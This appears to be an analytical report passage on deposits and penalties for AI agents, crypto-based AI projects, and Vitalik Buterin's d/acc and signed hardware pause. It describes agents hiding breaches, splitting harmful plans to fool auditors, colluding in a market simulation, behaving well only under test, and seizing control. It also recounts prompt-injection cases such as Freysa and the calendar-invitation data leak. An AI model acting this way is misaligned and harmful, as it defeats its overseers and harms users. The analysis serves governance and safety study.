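Suppose an agent can gain $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 20% chance that the judges catch it and take its deposit. If it keeps the gain either way, the deposit must exceed $5 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain (*p* × *D* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain). If the judges can also take back the gain, the deposit must exceed only $4 million, because the agent then has an 80% chance of gaining $1 million and a 20% chance of losing its deposit.

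The table gives the minimum deposit for a gain of $1 million that the agent keeps, and the yearly cost of tying up that deposit at 5% interest.

| Chance of detection | Minimum deposit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 million | $56,000 |
| 50% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| 20% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $5 million |

Deposits are a cost for honest agents too. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets, notes that a larger stake makes cheating less attractive but can make honest work more expensive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that if safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, careless ones will undercut them. A marketplace that required no deposits would have the same advantage over one that did.

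A deposit also has to cover everything the agent could do before anyone reacts. If an agent with a $5 million deposit commits ten such breaches at once, and the judges have an independent 20% chance of detecting each one, the agent has an 89% chance of losing its deposit. Its average loss is about $4.5 million, compared with a gain of $10 million.

### Harm to others and escape from punishment

The condition leaves out the harm that a breach does to other people. An agent that stands to gain $1 million needs the same deposit whether it would cause $1 million or $1 billion of damage. A deposit slightly above $5 million might deter the agent in both cases, but if it didn't, it would cover only about 0.5% of the $1 billion loss.

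Accidents are a bigger problem. Suppose a safety check costs $100,000 and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The check is worth $10 million to everybody else. But an agent with a $5 million deposit expects to save only $50,000 by running the check, even if the judges are certain to trace the accident to the agent. If it cares only about its own money, it will skip the check.

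Deposits are weakest against an AI that tries to take control. If it succeeded, it might control the judges or the blockchain, or have so much power that it no longer needed tokens. It would then have no chance of being punished, so the expected penalty for succeeding would be zero however large the deposit.

The risk of failing and losing its deposit might still deter the agent. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success and the judges take the deposit after every failure, then to deter the agent the deposit must exceed one ninety-ninth of what success is worth to it. For an agent that values success at $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, that is about $1 trillion. Hardly any agent could post that much, and the required deposit would rise quickly if success looked more likely.

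### Whether an agent minds losing money

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes a blockchain-based system in which agents own assets, hire one another and post collateral against the damage they might do. Agents with bad records would have to post more. But Xu also writes that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, and that nobody can imprison or fine an agent "in any meaningful way". If so, it is hard to see why losing a deposit would deter an agent.

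Losing the deposit may still deter whoever owns the agent and supplied the money, and this is probably the best use of a deposit. Xu recommends relying at first on the liability of the agent's human sponsor, then gradually shifting to insurance and the agent's own stake. That shift would move the penalty away from the sponsor, who is most likely to care about it.

An agent might care more about computing power than about money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of processor time, which an agent would forfeit for breaking a contract. The loss would matter to an agent that needs computing power for its own goals, but the threat of it would also give the agent a reason to hide its breaches.

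Some evidence suggests that language models respond to penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run competing companies in a simulated market. Each company repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and the two could raise their profits by dividing the products between them instead of competing. The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three sets of rules. Without intervention, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of the runs.

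This is a large effect, and the experiment needed no tokens. But the models' task was to make a profit, so a penalty worked directly against their goal. The program could also detect collusion from the quantities the companies produced. An agent with a goal other than profit, or one that can hide its actions, might respond very differently.

### Deciding that an agent has misbehaved

Unlike a cheating validator on Ethereum, Chaffer's trading agent may leave no proof of its offence, because a large sale could be an attempt to manipulate the price or an honest change of mind. Xu calls a version of this the oracle problem: a blockchain cannot observe the outside world, so somebody has to report what happened there. The blockchain also may not record what a payment was for, which matters because Xu warns that an agent with money could hire people to do what its own safeguards forbid, or bribe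 them to bypass security.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an agent's work into small pieces and sends each piece to a panel of auditors to judge. Ordinary software checks calculations, language models check most of the reasoning, and human experts take the hardest cases. The auditors, not the agents, put up the deposits. They submit their votes in encoded form and reveal them later, so that they cannot copy one another. A piece passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it.

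In the paper's worked example, a human auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and risks losing 8 for an incorrect one. A vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so an expert who reports a danger that the others miss could lose money. At the penalty rates chosen in the example, a dissenter loses between 2.8 and 4 units on average. Bittensor's validators have a similar incentive to predict the majority's view.

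The human panels also look less reliable than Huang and colleagues report. They consider five experts, with a 10% chance that any given one is malicious and a 30% chance that an honest one makes a mistake. Approval requires four votes. They calculate that a sound piece of work passes 84.7% of the time, but their own formula gives a much lower figure. Each expert votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is

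5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

The panel would therefore reject sound work more often than it would approve such work. If the experts are as likely to misjudge faulty work as sound work, the panel would approve faulty work about 7% of the time.

The calculations also assume that AI auditors are never malicious, which leaves out the most important case for misalignment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several language models may make the same mistake, and suggest using models from different families. They also acknowledge that auditors that see only separate pieces may miss an error that spans several of them. An agent could exploit this by dividing a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

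In a related method, the agent needs the auditors' approval before it takes a sensitive action, such as deleting files, transferring money or running arbitrary code. On two standard collections of agent tasks, WebArena and AgentBench, this reduced the rate of harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4%. The agents also completed more tasks, 71.8% instead of 67.3%, at an extra cost of 8.3%.

The improvement came from checking and repairing the agents' work, not from deposits, so it is not evidence that agents fear losing a stake. The average delay was only 340 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues give 7.5 seconds as the time for a typical audit by software and language models, so most actions presumably went ahead without a full audit, and human experts are very unlikely to have been involved.

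### Returning under a new identity

A caught agent can lose future business as well as its deposit. If its reputation is worth *W* in future profits, the condition becomes *p* × (*D* + *W*) > *G*. An agent with a deposit of $2 million and a reputation worth $3 million has as much to lose as one with a $5 million deposit and no reputation.

That holds only if the agent cannot start again under another name. Xu wants every agent to be able to create its own identity as soon as it starts running, without anyone's approval. A banned agent's operator could then run the same model with new keys, and the agent would lose only its deposit and the time it takes to rebuild a reputation. Rebuilding may not take long, because an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. It could then use that reputation to commit one large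 fraud.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes identifying an agent by a combination of its model's fingerprint, its behaviour over time, its cryptographic keys and a record of the person responsible for it. An operator can easily replace the keys, but the responsible person is much harder to replace. The fingerprint is probably not much more secure than the keys, since Sentient's own researchers helped to defeat ten fingerprinting schemes.

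Tomašev and colleagues would make this link compulsory by tying each agent's identity to the verified legal identity of its owner, including for agents that other agents create. This would make it much harder to return after a ban, but the network would no longer be permissionless. The deposit would also matter less, because a court that knows who the owner is can impose a larger penalty.

### Market rules that need no token

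Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might first emerge from many narrower agents that trade and share their skills, a possibility they call *patchwork AGI*. In that case, testing each agent separately would not be enough. They list 27 kinds of safeguard for a market of agents, and deposits are a small part of one of them. Before taking on a high-consequence task, an agent would place a bond in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

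Two of their other measures do take harm to others into account. One is a tax on activity that harms others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate text would pay a higher fee, because it makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate. The other is insurance, with higher premiums for agents that do riskier work. Both could work well for common, measurable harms, but they are much less useful for catastrophes, whose probability is hard to estimate and whose cost no insurer could pay.

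Several of the safeguards would work even if the agent did not care about money. Tomašev and colleagues want the market separated from the open internet and real financial systems, with a small number of monitored connections. People would approve important actions before they took effect, automatic circuit breakers would slow or pause trading when activity looked dangerous, and authorised overseers could stop individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the human reviewers, and they warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the central infrastructure.

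*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the collusion experiment. An agent moves between publicly defined states, for example from active to warned, fined and suspended, and can return through good behaviour. Each state can restrict what the agent can do. A suspended agent, for example, may lose access to a tool. This has an advantage over a fine because it limits the agent even if the agent is indifferent to the penalty.

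Pierucci and colleagues argue that to deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain. This is enough only if the monitors catch every breach. With a gain of $1 million, a penalty of $1.1 million and a 20% chance of detection, cheating still earns $780,000 on average. They also warn that agents can hide messages in ordinary text and behave well only during tests, so perfect detection seems unlikely.

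### What a blockchain adds

None of these market rules depends on a tradable token. A bank could hold the bonds in dollars, and a regulator could keep the register of agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that blockchain "does not make agents trustworthy", but that it does provide programmable payments, lasting identifiers and records that outsiders can check.

The main benefit of using crypto tokens for deposits is that no single company has to hold the money. Once an agent stakes its tokens, its owner cannot withdraw them to avoid a penalty, and a marketplace cannot quietly excuse a valuable customer unless the contract allows it. The code in *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, locks a separate stake for each task and divides forfeited stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. But the contract only carries out the verdict, so a fair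 penalty still depends on reliable judges.

A blockchain can also handle very small payments. Xu notes that card processors charge a minimum fee of about 30 cents, while an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. But agents do not need a blockchain to use money. Allen and colleagues point out that agents already have access to conventional financial services through software.

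Some of the infrastructure for agent deposits exists. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data and computing with stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, gives agents a public identity and a reputation record. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the standard relies on customer ratings for minor jobs and offers stronger checks for important ones. In one such check, validators with money at stake repeat the agent's work, which can show that the agent did the calculation it promised but not that the result was safe to use.

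The rest is at an early stage. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey published in August, finds that most of the research still consists of local protocols, proposed designs and single prototypes.

### Agents that already hold money

In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. The chatbot later promoted GOAT, a joke token that somebody else had created, and GOAT's market value briefly passed $1 billion. Ayrey could have switched Truth Terminal off, even though it looked like an independent investor.

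Freysa, a game from the same year, put an AI agent in charge of a prize fund. Its developers told the agent never to pay out the money and charged people to try to change its mind. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded the agent that its payment function was for receiving money, and it handed over about $47,000. A deposit would not have prevented this, because the agent misunderstood what it was doing rather than deciding that breaking the rule was worth a penalty.

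*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, where AI agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their running costs, and create successor agents. Some agents survived under market pressure and others died out. Some exploited quirks of the platform, and the descendants began to behave differently from one another.

These agents run in secure hardware that can create and seal their keys, so not even the person who launched an agent can extract its keys or sign in its place. But the owners of the machines can turn them off, a social network can close an agent's account, and an agent whose token collapses may be unable to pay for its computing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the agents' independence when it describes them as running with no human able to step in and stop them. Allen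 and colleagues make the general point that a wallet does not free an agent from the administrators of its servers.

Such an agent is much harder to stop if it can rent computing from many sellers who do not know what they are running. A deposit might then be one of the few things anyone could still take from it. Customers could demand a deposit before giving the agent work, but an agent that earned money by issuing tokens might not need customers. Even after losing a deposit, it could keep running as long as it could pay for computing.

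## Vitalik Buterin's defensive alternative and a blockchain-signed pause

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin doubts that anyone should build AI agents that support themselves. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning AI tools that keep responding to their user, rather than "new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life", which he considers the most likely to go rogue. He sees a use for blockchain economies that include AI systems, but HODL FM quotes him in February 2026 as wanting them "not for the sake of economies, but to enable more decentralized authority".

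Buterin also believes that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and he has proposed a way to switch off most of the world's large AI computers. Both positions are unusual for the founder of a crypto project.

### Simple rules for smarter agents

Buterin (2016), in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, argues that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers share much the same problem of controlling a complex, intelligent system with a simple, rigid one. He compares blockchain design to agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000. In both cases, the more intelligent agents may follow a rule literally while defeating its purpose. For example, an AI told to cure cancer might kill everyone, or freeze everyone if killing were forbidden.

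Buterin drew some of his remedies from a recent attack on The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. In June 2016 the attacker had used a flaw in the fund to divert tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether. The fund's rules put a long delay on every action, which gave people time to rescue the money by changing Ethereum itself. Buterin recommended such delays more widely. He also liked the idea of curators with enough power to save a fund from an attack but too little to do serious damage themselves. Programmers could then use formal verification, a mathematical check of a program's properties, to prove that a certain action takes at least seven days or that curators can block it for 48 hours.

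He accepted that nobody could prove an agent's honesty this way. He did not discuss another limit of the comparison. The delay worked because the diverted ether could move only as the fund's program allowed, but an AI that can copy itself to another computer or hire a person isn't confined to one program.

### Speeding up defence

*My techno-optimism* (2023) sets out the philosophy that Buterin calls *d/acc*. "Acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and should prefer those that don't depend on a central authority. He thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. For example, he argues that Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade.

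Buterin's later essay applies this to the ways an AI might take over. The AI could hack the world's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Secure software and hardware would help against hacking, and air filters, rapid tests and quickly made vaccines would help against a plague. He favours countering manipulation with tools such as Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with one another approve the correction.

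In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air and simple precautions by 60% of people are enough to end an outbreak. If filters have already reduced the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.5, and the precautions halve it again, each patient infects 0.75 others on average and the disease dies out. These defences work whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI, so they are worth investing in even if fears about AI prove wrong.

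Crypto's main contribution to this has been money. Buterin's essay describes Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work on air quality, vaccines and tests for airborne disease. It grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke token.

### Against a single controller and against full speed

Buterin fears a single controller because AI could remove a limit on power. A dictator has always needed many people to watch the population and fight wars, and those people could refuse. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees in 2023, and he worries that similar technology could let a board of five control a country. With surveillance everywhere and robot armies, such a regime might last forever.

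Buterin also doubts that people would accept a monopoly on advanced AI. He polled his followers on three social platforms, asking whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised for ten years by a single group. He named a different type of monopolist each time, including companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and people who follow the founder of a blockchain probably distrust central power more than most.

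But he does not share the confidence of effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin sympathises with them about medicine, where he thinks regulators' delays cause deaths. AI seems different to him because it may be a new kind of mind that overtakes people. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. He also denies that profit alone will lead people to the right technologies, and points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

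Buterin's objection to relying on many rival AIs is directly relevant to the other crypto projects. Supporters of this approach hope that no AI will grow strong enough to dominate the rest. Buterin has tried to maintain this kind of balance on Ethereum, where over 70% of the network once relied on a single program called Prysm. Its share fell below 45% only because people made a deliberate effort to reduce it. He expects a balance between superintelligent AIs to be far less stable, since the strongest could use its lead to improve itself, and people would be too weak to restore it. He thinks even a stable balance might leave humans as the AIs' pets.

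In 2025 Buterin wrote that many enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defence. Spreading AI widely may prevent a dictatorship by one company, but if attack is easier than defence, somebody may still cause a catastrophe or seize power by offering protection from one. Spreading AI widely also leaves open how people would keep any power over AIs.

Buterin hopes that people will eventually merge with AI, at first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds. This is much more speculative than his case for air filters. Merging would also need safeguards, because a device that can write to the brain would be a powerful tool for a tyrant.

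### Four roles for AI in crypto

Buterin (2024), in *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications*, divides the uses of AI in crypto into four roles:

| Role | Example | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Player | An AI trades in a market whose rules people set | Most workable |
| Interface | An AI in a crypto wallet warns its user about a scam | Promising, with risks |
| Rule-maker | A DAO lets an AI judge decide who gets paid | Needs extreme caution |
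| Objective | A network exists to create and run an AI | Interesting in the long term |

An AI player does limited damage when it makes a mistake, because it loses its own money and others can bet against it. An AI interface is riskier, because scammers can get the same assistant and adjust their fraud until the assistant doesn't flag it.

The objective role covers most of the projects that promise safer AGI. Buterin mentions Bittensor as a way to use crypto payments to produce better AI. He is more interested in a network that would keep a model encrypted throughout its training and use, with a DAO deciding who may supply data and who may query it. He expects such a model to have a built-in off switch and a way to refuse malicious requests. Both would depend on the DAO, and the no-off problem would remain if its members profited from keeping the model running. He warns that the encryption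 may require too much computation, that contributors could poison the data, and that the people who jointly hold the secrets might collude.

### Why a public AI judge invites attack

Suppose a DAO lets an AI model decide which projects receive grants. If the model is secret, applicants have to trust whoever runs it, and the DAO has gained little over an ordinary company. If the model is public, an attacker can download it and test applications on a private copy. If one wording in 10,000 gets a bad project approved, an applicant with a single attempt has almost no chance of finding it. An attacker who tries 30,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰), and then submits only that one.

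Cryptography seems to offer a solution. The DAO could keep the model secret and publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the hidden data. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and Buterin estimated that such a proof multiplies the computation needed for this part by less than four. For the remaining operations, the best systems of early 2024 multiplied it by about 200. If those operations were 1% of the work, the total computation would be about six times the original.

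Keeping the judge secret does not solve the problem, because AI models tend to share weaknesses. An attacker can train a substitute for the same task, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the hidden judge. The DAO would also have to limit who may query the judge and how often. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to check that they are unique humans, restricts its AI to images signed by its own cameras. That may not be enough, since researchers have fooled face-recognition systems with a patch worn on the forehead.

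In September 2025, the security researcher Eito Miyamura showed that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT reveal a user's private data. In *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, Richardson (2025) reports that Buterin saw this as a warning to anyone who wants an AI to allocate funding. He predicted that applicants would put "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they could.

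### AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel

Buterin's alternative is to let many AI models compete and have people check some of their answers. He describes the AIs as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. *Deep funding*, his scheme for paying the developers of open-source software, works like this:

1. The organisers map which projects depend on which others.
2. Jurors each receive a small random sample of questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much.
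3. Anyone can enter an AI model that answers the questions for the whole map.
4. The scheme combines the models' answers, giving each model the weight that makes the result fit the jurors' answers best.

Jurors compare two projects because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them.

Suppose one model gives project A 80% of the credit and another gives it 40%, while the jurors say 70%. Giving the first model a weight of three-quarters and the second a weight of one-quarter reproduces the jurors' answer. If the two models then give another project 60% and 20%, the combined answer is 50%, and no juror has to look at that project. With many questions, no set of weights will fit perfectly, so the scheme uses the weights that come closest.

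A model that falls for hidden instructions will tend to disagree with the jurors and be given less weight. But if jurors check 2% of the questions, a trick that fools every model on one question has a 98% chance of going unnoticed. Buterin's point about shared weaknesses suggests that such tricks exist.

In prediction markets, people bet on a future event and the price serves as a forecast. Many fail because few knowledgeable people bother to bet. Buterin expects AIs to fill the gap, since they will work for less than a dollar an hour and thousands of them might compete for a $50 subsidy. AIs could also settle most disputes about the outcome, so that people would decide only the few in which both sides keep raising their stakes.

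These methods suit questions that somebody can eventually answer. A jury can compare two pieces of software, but it can't reliably recognise a hidden backdoor in a model. Bets on human extinction are even less suitable, because nobody who bet correctly would be alive to collect.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes Buterin's February 2026 proposal for personal AI agents that would learn from their users' past actions and vote for them in DAOs. This might raise turnout, which was low in the Alliance's votes. BeTrueCore, which is developing a private voting system, objects that people should cast the votes themselves. The agents would also have to read each proposal, so its author could hide instructions to them in the text. If thousands of people used the same model, one set of hidden instructions could decide the vote.

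### Liability before a pause

Buterin thought the best argument against his 2023 essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all the defences he proposed, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work.

His first answer is legal liability, which would let victims sue those who use an AI, offer it as a service or develop it. He prefers to start with users, because they decide what the AI does, but he would include providers and developers because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines before an attack.

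Liability, like the agents' deposits, cannot compensate for mass death. It also does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

If Buterin decided that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Targeting hardware also avoids a weakness he sees in rules based on a model's cost. California's SB-1047 bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, well below that threshold.

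### How the signed pause would work

Buterin's most detailed version builds the pause into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers add a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each publish a digital signature every week.
3. The trusted chip lets the hardware run only if it receives all three signatures.
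4. The signatures do not name any machine, so the same three work on every machine in the world.
5. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, all the hardware stops once the current week's permission runs out.

Until the bodies decided to use it, the system would require little more of developers than a weekly internet connection. Buterin sees this inconvenience as an advantage because it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

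The blockchain is an optional addition, meant only to prevent secret exemptions from a pause. Without it, the three bodies could announce a pause but secretly give their signatures to one army, whose machines would keep running while everybody else's stopped. The trusted chip could therefore also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. The army would have to publish the signatures to obtain the proof, and anyone could then copy them to keep their own machines running.

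A company could also publish the signatures on its website, but it could show different versions to different people. A blockchain with many independent validators makes that much harder. On Ethereum, validators with about two-thirds of the stake would probably have to sign a false version before a well-designed chip accepted it. The scheme needs no token of its own, and token holders get no vote on the pause.

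### What depends on chip makers and states

Manufacturers, not the blockchain, have to install the trusted chip and make it hard to remove. Governments have to require it, inspect data centres and keep unlocked hardware off the market. Buterin proposes random inspections and argues that a hardware lock makes exemptions harder than a law ordering people to stop. That is true for machines that have the lock, but a state with its own chip factory could make military hardware without it.

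Older machines would have no lock either. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new machine has the lock, and the old ones stay in use. Half of all computing power would still be unlocked after one year, 10% after about 3.3 years and 1% after about 6.6. Retiring old machines would speed this up, but a scheme meant for a world three years from AGI might still be ready too late.

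The choice of three signatures out of three favours stopping. Suppose each body has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger and refusing to sign, and a 2% chance each year of refusing by mistake or under pressure. If they act independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of stopping in a real danger | Chance of a wrongful stop each year |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 88% | 6% |
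| Two of three | 50% | 0.1% |

A wrongful stop would do a lot of harm, because the signatures cannot keep a hospital's AI running while stopping a weapons laboratory's. This all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but it also makes the bodies more reluctant to act in a real emergency. Their independence is also doubtful, since the same few governments might fund all three.

The signing keys would be an obvious target. Anyone who destroyed one could halt the world's industrial AI until the key was replaced. An AI that wanted to end a pause would need to steal all three keys or persuade the people who hold them. Thieves have already obtained the keys to the Alliance's bridges, where far less was at stake.

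Even a perfect pause would take up to a week to start, which may be too slow to stop an AI that is already spreading. People could still use the remaining 1–10% of computing power to run dangerous models or look for more efficient training methods. Buterin admits that the pause is temporary, because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

### Too weak or too centralised

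People who want stronger central control can argue that d/acc relies too much on having time to react. Buterin is encouraged by how societies dealt with smog and ozone damage, but those problems developed slowly enough for people to see the harm and correct it. A misaligned superintelligence might not leave time for correction. Defences also have to cover every route an attacker could take, and air filters, for example, would not stop an AI from crashing the power grid.

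One alternative is to let only a multinational consortium build advanced AI. A more extreme idea is Bostrom's hypothetical "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that would send encrypted video and audio to computers for inspection. Buterin replies that a central authority can itself be the source of danger, and points to government funding of risky virus research, which may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits. He thinks the plan risks combining the dangers of a race with those of a monopoly, and that any limits should apply to everyone equally. Amodei's 2026 proposal, which would protect an American lead during a slowdown, is open to the same criticism.

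The opposite complaint is that a decentraliser should oppose a pause controlled by three international bodies. Guillaume Verdon, whom *The slow death of the accelerationist* identifies as the e/acc figure "Beff Jezos", debated Buterin in April 2026. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Buterin himself complained in 2023 about plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

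Buterin's best defence is that the signers would have very little other power. They could not read anyone's data, choose which models people build or let a friend keep running AI while everyone else stops. In this respect they resemble the curators he recommended in 2016, who could stop an attack but not carry one out. Still, any body that can halt the world's AI every week could threaten to withhold its signature unless it is given money or policy changes. Requiring two signatures out of three would weaken that threat but also make a justified pause harder to start.

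The exemption for consumer hardware is the hardest part to reconcile with crypto's own AI projects. Covenant-72B's contributors used data-centre processors, which the lock would cover, but more than half of the outside machines that trained Pluralis-8B had gaming cards. If networks like Pluralis-8B's become able to train frontier models, a pause would have to cover gaming computers in people's homes, which is the kind of control Buterin designed his scheme to avoid.

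## Whether open, token-based control changes catastrophic risk

The pause Buterin proposes would give three international bodies the power to stop most of the world's industrial AI hardware, while most token projects aim for AI that no single body controls. The table compares all eight cases by who can change the system, who can stop it, and what is meant to make it behave safely.

| Case | Who can change it | Who can stop it | What should keep its behaviour safe |
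|---|---|---|---|
| SingularityNET's Hyperon | Goertzel's core team; later, participants in a public network | The core team; unclear after the move to a public network | Readable reasoning and a compassionate goal system, still missing in May 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Alliance | The member foundations; stakers vote on settings and software | The foundations, for the services they run | Nothing specific |
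| Bittensor | Any two of three keyholders | The same keyholders can pause the chain, but not the miners' machines | Validators' scores, if a subnet's owner chooses to test for safety |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI during training; now anyone with a copy | Covenant AI during training; now nobody | Nothing that its paper describes |
| Pluralis | The company; later, the model's shareholders | The company; later, only most machine owners leaving at once | Participants who monitor the model's answers |
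| Sentient | The owners and anyone who downloads the weights | Nobody at present; the owners, if OML 2.0 works | Training in chosen values, and fines for licensed hosts |
| Deposits for AI agents | The agent's owner | The owner or whoever runs the server | The threat of losing the deposit |
| Buterin's signed pause | Chip makers and the governments that regulate them | Any one of three international bodies | Nothing; the pause only buys time |

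### Exact about money, vague about models

The projects' rules about money are very precise. The Alliance set its conversion rates to six decimal places, Bittensor issues half a TAO every 12 seconds, and Covenant AI's Gauntlet pays according to the square of a participant's lead over the lowest scorer. The voting rules are nearly as precise. But neither the Alliance's founding announcements nor the Covenant-72B paper specifies which dangerous abilities to test for or what result would prevent a release. Sentient did fix some of its model's behaviour in place, namely its support for crypto and personal freedom.

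This is partly because designers specify what a blockchain can enforce, and it cannot judge a model's behaviour.

The cases differ most in who could stop them. A few people could still halt most of what the Alliance, Bittensor, Pluralis and the Hyperon team run themselves. That is useful in an emergency, but it undermines the claim that nobody can seize these systems. The makers of Covenant-72B and Sentient's Dobby published the weights, so nobody can recall those models. This doesn't depend on having a token, since DeepSeek's free models have none and can't be recalled either.

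### Payments and votes around ordinary services

In a 2025 review, Mafrur examines whether AI tokens decentralise AI or only appear to. The review compares ten tokens, including those of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and Bittensor, by where the computing happens and what the token is for. Many add payment and voting to conventionally run services. SingularityNET's AI services, for example, run on external servers, and customers use the blockchain to find and pay for them. Ocean's blockchain recorded who could use a dataset, while the data was stored elsewhere.

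The blockchain therefore protects the payment but does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Some networks hold the payment in escrow, and others could send the same task to several providers and pay only if their answers agree. Comparing answers can work for labelling pictures, but it costs more and is little help with a forecast or an essay, which may have no single right answer.

Mafrur also points out that a central provider usually tests its service and can withdraw a harmful model, whereas a decentralised platform may have nobody responsible for doing either. Alethea AI, which makes AI characters, has tried moderation by councils and votes, but this is still experimental. A more promising idea in the review is a "red-team DAO" that would pay people to find a model's failures. This would use tokens to improve a model's behaviour directly, and Bittensor's subnets could probably support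 it.

The review came out before Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, whose training itself was spread across many owners' machines. Its criticism therefore applies much better to the Alliance than to those models.

### The case for spreading power

In *Plural AI*, technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) makes a strong case for putting AI in many hands. He fears concentrated power more than widespread AI.

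Naam groups AI with the printing press and the internet, as technologies that help people learn and act, rather than with nuclear weapons. Rulers have often called such technologies too dangerous for ordinary people. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI wrote that printing could spread evils as well as useful books, and that the Church therefore had to control the presses. Martin Luther's use of the presses later broke the Church's monopoly. Naam thinks a single controller of AI would also be self-interested, and that nobody could correct its mistakes.

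He also denies that AI has to become a monopoly. People can switch between language models much more easily than between operating systems. In his view, competition between several closed companies already makes the world much safer than one dominant laboratory would, and open weights make it safer still. He would like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own.

The argument depends heavily on the comparison with printing, but a press cannot pursue its own goals or help its owner design a virus. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about how dangerous the technology is, and Naam's conclusion doesn't follow for someone who thinks the danger is substantial. Naam also says that much of the benefit comes from having several companies, which requires neither open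 weights nor tokens.

### The June 2026 suspension

The US government showed how easily it could cut off a centrally controlled model on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

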